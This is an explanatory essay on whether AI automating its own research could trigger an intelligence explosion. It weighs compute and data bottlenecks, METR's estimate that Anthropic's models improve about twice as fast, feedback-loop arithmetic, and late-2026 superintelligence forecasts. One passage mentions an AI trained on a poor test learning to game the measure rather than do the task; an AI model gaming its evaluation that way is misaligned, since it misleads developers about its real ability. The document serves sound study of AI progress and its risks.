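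Neither estimate is solid. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently, the first estimate fell to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, although they describe the result as qualitatively similar. They also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, which would make research compute nine times training compute. A constant error in this ratio would cancel out of the calculation, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

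Another problem with the historical data is that computing power per researcher rose between 2014 and 2024, whereas an intelligence explosion would push it far below any level observed in that period. How companies used extra chips is therefore weak evidence of how well millions of AI researchers would work with almost no computing power each.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheap survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If doubling either one alone would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, researchers and computing power are complements.

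The usual reply to the compute objection is that researchers can learn from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already use very small models to predict how large ones will perform, and that more research could improve these predictions. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed saving isn't enough, and the predictions would have to keep getting better. If AI researchers could learn everything from experiments a thousandth of full size, the company could run a thousand times as many, but the number of experiments would then stop growing while the workforce kept growing.

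Predicting from small experiments is hard because some improvements show up only in large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example using "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network processes each fragment of text. This design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. If training runs stopped growing, researchers would no longer gain efficiency from using such methods at ever larger scales.

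Davidson accepts that this counts against a software explosion but expects the effect to be small. He guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, which is too short a time for growth in training runs to explain much of the measured gain. Outside researchers who compare methods from many years apart face a bigger distortion. He wants companies to publish the data that would show whether his guess is right.

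Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan adds that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates have typically been too high. A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), an online discussion of the figures, pointed out that the strongest models, Fable and Mythos, could still have used more, since the figure covers only "most" models.

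Anthropic has shown that AI can improve quickly without giant training runs, but not that it could keep improving quickly with a fixed stock of chips. If frontier models don't need ever larger training runs, near-frontier experiments don't have to use ever more computing power, which makes Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic version less worrying. But a modest final training run can follow an enormous number of experiments, and the 10²⁶ figure covers only the training of the models. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

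A company that ran short of chips could also buy more. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for hardware, which allows more experiments and larger models. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this economic loop can raise capabilities even if algorithms don't improve. It is slower than the software loop, and so far companies have paid for most of their expansion with investors' money instead of revenue. A compute bottleneck could therefore turn a software explosion into a slower expansion that depends on building factories and raising money.

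### Research tasks that AI cannot do

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work 20 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 4.5, but the other ten stay as they were, so the project takes 14.5 days:

100 ÷ (10 + 90/20) ≈ 6.9 times faster

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI can take over all but ten days of the work. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take ten days, so the speed-up could never exceed tenfold. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The remaining work might be a decision that a company trusts only a person to make, or a kind of problem that AI keeps getting wrong. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people complete in hours or days.

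Amdahl's law assumes that nothing can replace the slow part. In practice, researchers can sometimes replace scarce human work with a lot of automated work, for instance by running every variant of an experiment instead of asking an expert to choose one. Tadepalli allows for this with another elasticity of substitution, this time between research tasks. If people do a share h of the tasks and AI labour is unlimited, the same staff can do at most this many times as much research as they could without AI:

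limit = (1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

With σ at zero, this gives the same limits as Amdahl's law. Tadepalli uses 0.61, and the limits become far higher.

| Share of tasks left to people | Limit if σ = 0 | Limit if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | About 6 times |
| 10% | 10 times | About 370 times |
| 1% | 100 times | About 134,000 times |

So "AI can do 90% of the research" could mean a tenfold speed-up or a several-hundredfold one. The last 10% of tasks are probably the hardest to work around, which is a reason to expect a lower σ for them than for research in general. An average over all tasks could hide this difference completely.

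The share of the work left to people would also keep shrinking. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek model an economy where research in each sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces infinite growth within six years. Davidson and colleagues find that hard-to-automate tasks do not change this result if automation advances fast enough.

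If the human share of research halved every year, Amdahl's limit would double every year, and the remaining tasks might never hold progress back for long. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) find a slower decline when automation depends on accumulating data. In the case where AI eventually takes over every task, the share left to people falls as a power of time. If the share were proportional to 1/t, for example, going from 10% to 5% would take as long as it had taken to reach 10%, and going from 5% to 2.5% would take twice that long.

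Farboodi and colleagues still get explosive economic growth once their model includes investment in more capital. A software intelligence explosion would not have that help because it has to run on existing chips. We need evidence to tell which of the two patterns AI research will follow, and Chan and colleagues say that data are lacking on which tasks will stay difficult and how much those tasks would slow progress.

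The same arithmetic applies to the AI system being improved, because AI may be good at improving only some of its parts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient and can't improve the other, the total computing power needed falls by slightly less than half.

Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls. They expect AI to help most where checking a change takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less where it takes many, such as designing a new kind of network. Some of the easily checked changes also have limited room for improvement. If code already runs at 50% of a chip's possible speed, no amount of intelligence can more than double that speed. A laboratory in such a spurt could easily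 mistake it for the start of an intelligence explosion.

### Data from slow experiments

A shortage of training data could also slow progress. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, the internet will probably not provide new material fast enough to sustain even today's pace. Human experts can write more examples, but they may struggle to demonstrate skills no human has.

Mathematics and programming have largely avoided this problem because a computer can check each proof or program automatically. If each check takes one second, a single checker can run about 2.6 million checks in a month. In biology, one experiment on growing cells might take a month and produce an ambiguous result. A laboratory can run many experiments at once, but each requires money and equipment, and researchers often need the result of one experiment to choose the next sensibly.

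AI research, like programming, mostly does not depend on biological data, so a shortage of that data would do little to slow the feedback loop, although it could keep the resulting AI from becoming an outstanding biologist.

Some critics doubt that AI research is easy to check. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, quotes Cindy Wu, who argues that most of the work in making AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can improve on without gaming them. If a company rewards an AI for scoring well on a poor test, it gets an AI that is good at the test but not necessarily at the task the test was meant to measure.

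Patel, a podcaster who expects superintelligence by 2030, answers that several good measures already exist. One is how well a model predicts text it has never seen, which developers call its pretraining loss. Others are how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it can solve, and whether it could work out general relativity if trained only on texts written before 1700. These measures would apply to any kind of AI, and each would be hard to pass by memorising answers.

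Wu's objection still partly holds. Kaplan calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool, but it measures a model before the later training that teaches it to solve science problems, write code and work as an assistant. Patel's other measures are good tests of learning ability, but none tests whether a system can run a hospital or negotiate a treaty. Whether learning ability is enough depends on how much a fast learner could pick up about such work from limited experience.

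Patel also commissioned a study that compared public collections of training text and network designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did. The gains from data came mainly from better ways of filtering text and generating artificial examples. This work requires machine-learning researchers, not experts in medicine or law, so an automated AI researcher could plausibly do it.

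This helps his case, even though "most progress comes from data" may sound like an argument that AI will run out of data. Cunningham and colleagues cite a related argument that most advances in algorithms let models get more out of the same data. But filtering can only select from what people have recorded, and artificial examples are hard to trust where nobody can check them, so neither can supply the result of a drug trial that nobody has run.

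### The time that training takes

Some research takes time no matter how many researchers are available. Chan and colleagues identify training runs as the most important case, because they can last three months or more. During that time, the company can't use the new model to help design the next one. Ord showed that a minimum generation time like this rules out infinite growth at a finite date, though progress could still be extremely fast.

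One workaround is to keep improving the same model. After the long initial run, developers can train it further on particular skills, give it better tools or change how it reasons. Each round can take much less than three months. Nobody knows how far one base model can be improved this way before developers have to replace it.

A company could also use better algorithms to shorten the run. Suppose a discovery makes training three times as efficient. A model that took three months to train then takes one, and the loop runs three times as fast. But the one-month run only reaches the old level of ability, and a much better model may still take three months. An automated research team would have to make discoveries fast enough to shorten training and improve the models at the same time. Early results were modest. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries reduced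 a language model's training time by 1%, which would take less than a day off a three-month run.

Kaplan's figures suggest that some frontier runs could already be much shorter. At 40% of its top speed, an Nvidia H100 chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 100,000 of them would need about a month for 10²⁶:

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2,500,000 seconds ≈ 29 days

This is a rough minimum, because a company rarely uses all its chips for one training run, and training an agent on tasks that take hours means waiting hours for each attempt. Such delays could matter more as developers train AI on longer tasks, because extra chips let a model make more attempts in parallel but don't make each attempt much faster.

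### Could AI accelerate only in narrow fields?

Even if the loop gets past all these obstacles, it could accelerate AI research without accelerating much else. Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by dividing AI's abilities into narrow capabilities, which help it find better algorithms, and broad capabilities, which help it do valuable work in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so the loop can run even if the broad ones barely improve.

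In one model, the pace of broad progress depends on how much each gain in algorithmic efficiency adds to AI's broad capabilities, and on whether that amount shrinks. Suppose each 1% gain in efficiency raises the growth rate of efficiency by 0.2%, so that AI research accelerates. If each 1% gain also makes further gains 0.1% less useful for broad capabilities, broad progress still accelerates, but only half as sharply. If the loss is 0.3% instead, broad progress slows down even as AI research keeps accelerating.

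This could happen if larger and more efficient models were enough to surpass people at improving algorithms but not in practical fields where data are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues find it plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. They stress that the real boundary would be less clear-cut than in the model. Mathematics, most programming and other work that can be checked quickly might all accelerate together, with large but very uneven effects on the economy.

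One reader told Patel that his picture of fast progress didn't match people's everyday experience of using AI at work. Patel agrees that current systems are worse than people at almost everything, and describes GPT-6 as a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. But he replies that GPT-3 was narrow too, and GPT-6 is far better at basically everything. If AI researchers made that much progress in a single year, he expects the resulting system to be generally capable in the way people are, and soon afterwards better than people at everything.

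He supports this with the history of AI methods. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also proved good at predicting all kinds of text and generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and those methods now help in many other fields. On this view, a narrow AI researcher would keep finding methods that work broadly, even if it couldn't use most of the skills they produced.

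These examples are real, but they come from a list of successes that leaves out the many improvements that helped with only one kind of task. Better evidence for Patel is that AI agents' success rate on real freelance projects rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months, while AI was making its great advances in mathematics. Many of those projects can't be checked automatically, so some of the progress must have come from transfer between skills or from training aimed at such work. The evidence against him is that models still make most of their errors on *Humanity's First Exam*, the 2026 test by Kelly and colleagues, by misreading images, even after years of rapid gains in reasoning.

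This distinction matters for superintelligence because AI would have to excel in virtually every field, so the fields that improve slowly would determine when it arrives. A narrow explosion might produce an AI that is far better than any human at designing neural networks within a year, while its medical judgment improved only as fast as doctors could observe how patients responded to treatment. Chan and colleagues consider it possible that AI will become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and computer security long before it becomes superhuman in general.

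An automated AI researcher could still shorten that wait by inventing systems that learn from fewer examples. People become good doctors after seeing thousands of patients rather than millions, so human-level skill does not in principle require an enormous amount of experience. If such a system learned as efficiently as people do, and a company could run copies of it in many hospitals at once and combine what they learned, the shortage of data would matter much less. Patel's test with the unfamiliar video game measures something close to this ability, which he names as one of the main remaining differences between people and current AI.

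## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is already speeding up AI research, at least at Anthropic. METR estimated on November 5, 2026, that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. But a feedback loop can double the pace of progress and still be too weak to keep progress accelerating without more chips or people. Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September 2026 that the loop had about 60% of the strength needed to do that.

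### Code, uplift and progress

People often confuse three quantities: the share of code that AI writes, the uplift that researchers get from AI, and the speed at which the models themselves improve. These can differ without contradicting each other. At Anthropic in 2026, for example, AI wrote over 80% of the code, estimates of uplift ranged from about two to twelve times, and models improved about twice as fast as before.

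The share of code written by AI is the easiest indicator to measure and the least informative. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. If engineers still write as much code by hand as they used to, an 80% share means the company produces five times as much code. If they write only a fifth as much as before, the total hasn't changed, and whether they save any time depends on how long they spend instructing the AI and checking its work.

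Anthropic reports that its engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Its *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Code is also only part of a researcher's job. Suppose it was a third of the job before AI, and that research output depends on code and everything else in those proportions. If the amount of code grows eightfold and nothing else changes, output only doubles:

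8^(1/3) = 2

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put the same eightfold figure into several standard economic models and found a more than twofold uplift in all of them. He assumed that a line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025, which may well be too generous because AI tends to write long code. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

Uplift is in turn much larger than the effect on overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling of progress to the uplift it would require. Models improve through both better software and more training compute. If each had supplied half of past progress and compute kept growing at its old rate, software progress would have to triple to double the total:

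½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2

Software progress depends on both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers get faster, progress grows with the square root of their work, so tripling it takes nine times as much work. Cotra estimates that it takes four to nine times as much, given uncertainty about how large the acceleration is and how much of it comes from AI. She then raises the estimate to perhaps ten times, because several months of faster research have already used up some of the easier ideas.

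That is close to the roughly twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff informally report from using internal models. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside. This would be worth more than hiring ten times as many people, because they would duplicate some of each other's work. But she assumes in her calculation that AI caused most of the doubling, so the result can show only that the two figures are compatible.

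Anthropic has published more direct measures of automation. According to Chan and colleagues, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work by itself in March 2026, with people supervising only at a high level, and 26% by August. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This doesn't mean Anthropic can train models 52 times as fast, because its engineers have presumably already tuned the code they use for real training runs.

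### What happens when people measure uplift

Asking people how much AI helps them is easy, but they may report a speedup when AI has slowed them down. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers working on projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, a result that *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* (2026) also reports. The developers had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed that it had.

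The trial tested early-2025 tools on code that the developers already knew thoroughly, so it is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. A follow-up (METR, 2026) pointed towards a speed-up but probably underestimated it. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back tasks that they might have had to do by hand, so the experiment lost some of the people and tasks for which AI helped most. The original trial had largely avoided this problem.

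A pilot study from November 2026 avoids this by giving every participant AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model). People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

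This is the clearest evidence that newer models help researchers more than older ones did. But it covers only one task, with an easily measured result, and measures only the improvement from one model to another. The total gain over working without AI would be larger if Opus 4.6 also helped.

Staff surveys have been the main evidence within AI companies, but they have had problems. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey to argue that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey provided little evidence for it, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer to one question as a no.

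Another difficulty is that "four times more productive" can mean several things. In April 2026 Anthropic put the uplift from Mythos at about four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict interpretation called serial labour acceleration. Under this interpretation, a fourfold uplift means that AI tools are as useful to the company as having its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI. The post calls it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that level. A researcher who says "four times" may instead be thinking of the tasks they now give to AI, some of which they would never have done themselves.

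### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR went beyond surveys by sending people into Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time researchers there from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

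The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. METR compared Anthropic's rate of progress on this scale since October 2025 with its rate from March 2024 to October 2025. The newer rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty, because the result also depends on how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR's possible explanations were that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR judged the rate for well-specified tasks to be "around twice" the earlier rate,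 but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

The estimate also relies on models that outsiders can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump when Mythos appeared, with the same pace before and after, could explain the results from the public models alone. The internal models make that explanation hard to maintain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, and found the later slope was still 1.63 times the earlier one.

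METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

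Readers can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the public has to take that finding largely on trust.

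Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

There is some sign that the redacted evidence supports the headline figure. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two and that one indicator in it implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two.

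The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to measure, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July may have passed the company's early warning threshold, although the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

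### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

If AI caused 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, Anthropic's models would be improving at about 1.2 times the old rate without it:

1.9 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.18

The 80% figure is a guess, and METR's reasons for it are redacted. Two critics have proposed explanations that would make AI's share much smaller.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, an online thread that began in 2024, that Anthropic may simply have gotten the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then to explain the change. Anthropic's models showed no similar change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled.

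Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) makes this more plausible. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it studied and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. METR's view that other factors influenced the start of Anthropic's acceleration is also consistent with this. But even if reasoning training explains why progress sped up in late 2025, it may not explain why progress was still fast in October 2026, when Anthropic's staff had much better AI to work with. If reasoning training is the cause, Anthropic's models should keep improving at a roughly steady rate, as OpenAI's did after the break in their trend, whereas if AI's help is the cause, the rate should keep rising as the AI gets better.

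The other critic is Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, who accepts that AI made researchers faster but points out that faster researchers need more experiments. A company whose staff suddenly have far more ideas to test has a strong reason to give them more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training models, which is a different budget. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

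software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% would leave 44% for AI's labour. Tadepalli's estimate is under 50%, and he argues that it doesn't depend on this formula.

Whether those extra experiments count as AI's contribution is partly a matter of definition, since the company might not have wanted them without AI. But the distinction is essential for a software intelligence explosion, in which the number of chips is fixed. If nearly half of the gain came from giving researchers more computing power, a company with no more chips to give them would see a much smaller acceleration from the same AI.

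### Evidence from outside Anthropic

OpenAI's data show an even sharper change in pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of its own code, using log-perplexity (lower is better). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who accepted that publishing the losses would show competitors where OpenAI stood but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

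Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely options that a model is choosing between. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the break and 14% a year after it.

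*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that mostly public information explains the sevenfold jump in OpenAI's pace. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Spud, a model from around March 2026, then brought together two years of research that Greg Brockman, the company's president, described as coming to fruition at once. Larger training runs followed, using computing power that had been available for some time. On this account, human researchers did most of the work before 2026, but the gains appeared in the loss record only later, which would make the record unusually flat before the break and unusually steep after it. Less than a year of data after the break is not enough to tell a burst of this kind from a lasting change in pace, so the jump does not establish that AI has made OpenAI's research seven times as fast.

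Loss also leaves out a large part of what makes models useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, an early reasoning model. Their losses were roughly the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining, whose effects loss doesn't measure.

The reverse has also happened. OpenAI's loss has broken from its trend, while broader capability indices have not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation that METR researchers published on December 5. Models may differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens before they answer. A model that makes better immediate predictions might gain less from long reasoning, so its final scores would improve less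 than expected from its loss. METR offered this as a hypothesis and had reviewed it less thoroughly than its usual research.

Time horizons measure what an AI can do without help. In March 2025, horizons were around an hour, and METR found that they were doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on November 20 that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They also usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

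A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, and much of a researcher's work has no answer that a program can check, so a company can't hand over just any three days of that work. Still, an agent that fails half the time can save a lot of work if checking its result takes minutes. The trend is good evidence that uplift should be rising quickly, though it doesn't show by how much.

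### Is the feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much research productivity must rise when AI improves by one ECI point for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. To calculate this, they set the return to research, r, at 1, so that 1% more research effort eventually gives 1% more algorithmic efficiency. They also use a value of 6.5 for how strongly capability responds to efficiency, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points.

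Suppose that AI improves by one point and research productivity rises by 10% as a result. Efficiency eventually rises by 10% too, which adds 0.65 points. That is less than the point the loop started with, so the next round is smaller and the effect dies away. For the loop to return a full point, the rise in productivity has to be at least:

1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15, or 15%

From reported figures on engineers' uplift, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has actually added about 9% since the launch of coding agents. At 9%, one point returns about 0.59 points, which return about 0.34, and so on. The total is limited:

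1 ÷ (1 − 0.59) ≈ 2.4 points

Even a loop this weak can have a large effect. If staff and chips kept growing at their old rates, the pace of progress would eventually settle at about 2.4 times what it would have been without the loop. METR estimates that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, which is about what one would expect from a feedback loop that cannot sustain itself.

One ECI point corresponds to about 15% more efficiency, and software that is 15% more efficient can run about 15% more copies of an AI researcher on the same chips. So once AI does all the research, the extra copies would be enough for the loop to reach the 15% threshold, even if they were no cleverer. Before that point, people still do part of the work, and the extra copies can't speed up that part.

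The 9% is an average over the period since coding agents appeared, so it may understate the current value. Early agents mostly completed lines of code or fixed small bugs, while recent ones run experiments. If each of the first ten points of improvement had raised productivity by 4% and each of the next ten by 14%, the average would be 9%, but the loop would already be close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

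METR's November findings allow a rough update. According to dprkay, AECI has been rising by about 29 points a year on METR's chart. The table shows the average gain per point for different levels of uplift after a year. It assumes that AI gave no uplift at the start and that AECI and ECI points are the same size.

| Uplift after 29 points | Average gain in productivity per point |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.4% |
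| 4 times | 4.9% |
| 12 times | 8.9% |
| 58 times | 15% |

Anthropic's staff report a twelvefold uplift, but even that gives only about 9%, the same as the September estimate. The figure is low because models have been improving so fast that the uplift is spread over many points. To reach the threshold on average, researchers would have had to become nearly sixty times as productive in one year, and nobody has claimed an increase close to that.

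The gain per point in the most recent months may differ from the average. In April 2026, about halfway through the period, Anthropic claimed an uplift of four. Rising from four to twelve over the remaining 14 or 15 points requires a gain of about 8% per point. But if Redwood's doubts were right and the true figure in April was only two, reaching twelve by October would require about 13% per point, close to the 15% threshold. Somebody who distrusts the April figure but accepts the October one therefore has more reason to worry about the loop. The threshold may also be lower than 15%, since it would be about 13% if r were 1.2. I think the loop was probably still too weak in October, but these figures are too rough to rule out that it was strong enough.

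In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought concluded that AI would automate research much sooner than he had thought, but he became only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. The link from better models to more research labour looked much stronger to him than before. He changed his mind less about whether more labour can keep producing progress when computing power is fixed. He thinks a doubling of speed without an obvious shortage of chips counts against the most pessimistic views, but a shortage could still appear later.

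Tadepalli's argument weakens even that evidence. If Anthropic gave its faster researchers more computing power for experiments, the past year did not test what happens when chips are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside each laboratory among the figures they most want from AI companies. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic, but the company redacted them.

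## When do experts expect superintelligence?

Forecasts from late 2026 range from next year to several decades away, and some researchers doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen. The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. On the same condition, the safety researcher Paul Christiano gives superintelligence about a one-in-three chance within a year. Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. The best-known large survey of AI researchers pointed to the 2040s for human-level AI, but it dates from 2023, before AI agents could do much useful research.

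### Forecasts in December 2026

Several people published new forecasts in November because METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which the AI Futures Project produced in five days to get its numbers out quickly, warns that the modelling might contain errors. Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, spoke to Patel as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Patel had explained his own change of mind three days earlier in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews these updates and gives a slightly more cautious one.

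The heads of the three leading American AI companies have also spoken about timing. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala) reports the view of Google DeepMind's chief executive. Anthropic's chief executive gave his in an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), and *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) covers a podcast with the head of OpenAI. The website Metaculus covers a wider group, combining the predictions of hundreds or thousands of users.

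| Who | Event | Forecast | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | 10 November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | 10 November 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year | 16 November 2026 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | 27 November 2026 |
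| Ege Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 | 27 November 2026 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | 27 November 2026 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 | 13 November 2026 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% | 18 November 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI | In two to three years | October 2026 |
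| Dario Amodei | "Powerful AI" | Likely if scaling laws hold for another year or two | June 2026 |
| Sam Altman | "The singularity" | We are on the eve of it, no date | 6 December 2026 |
| Metaculus users | First general AI system | Median November 2030 | Second half of 2026, before November |
| Metaculus users | Time from weak AGI to superintelligence | Median 28 months | Second half of 2026, before November |

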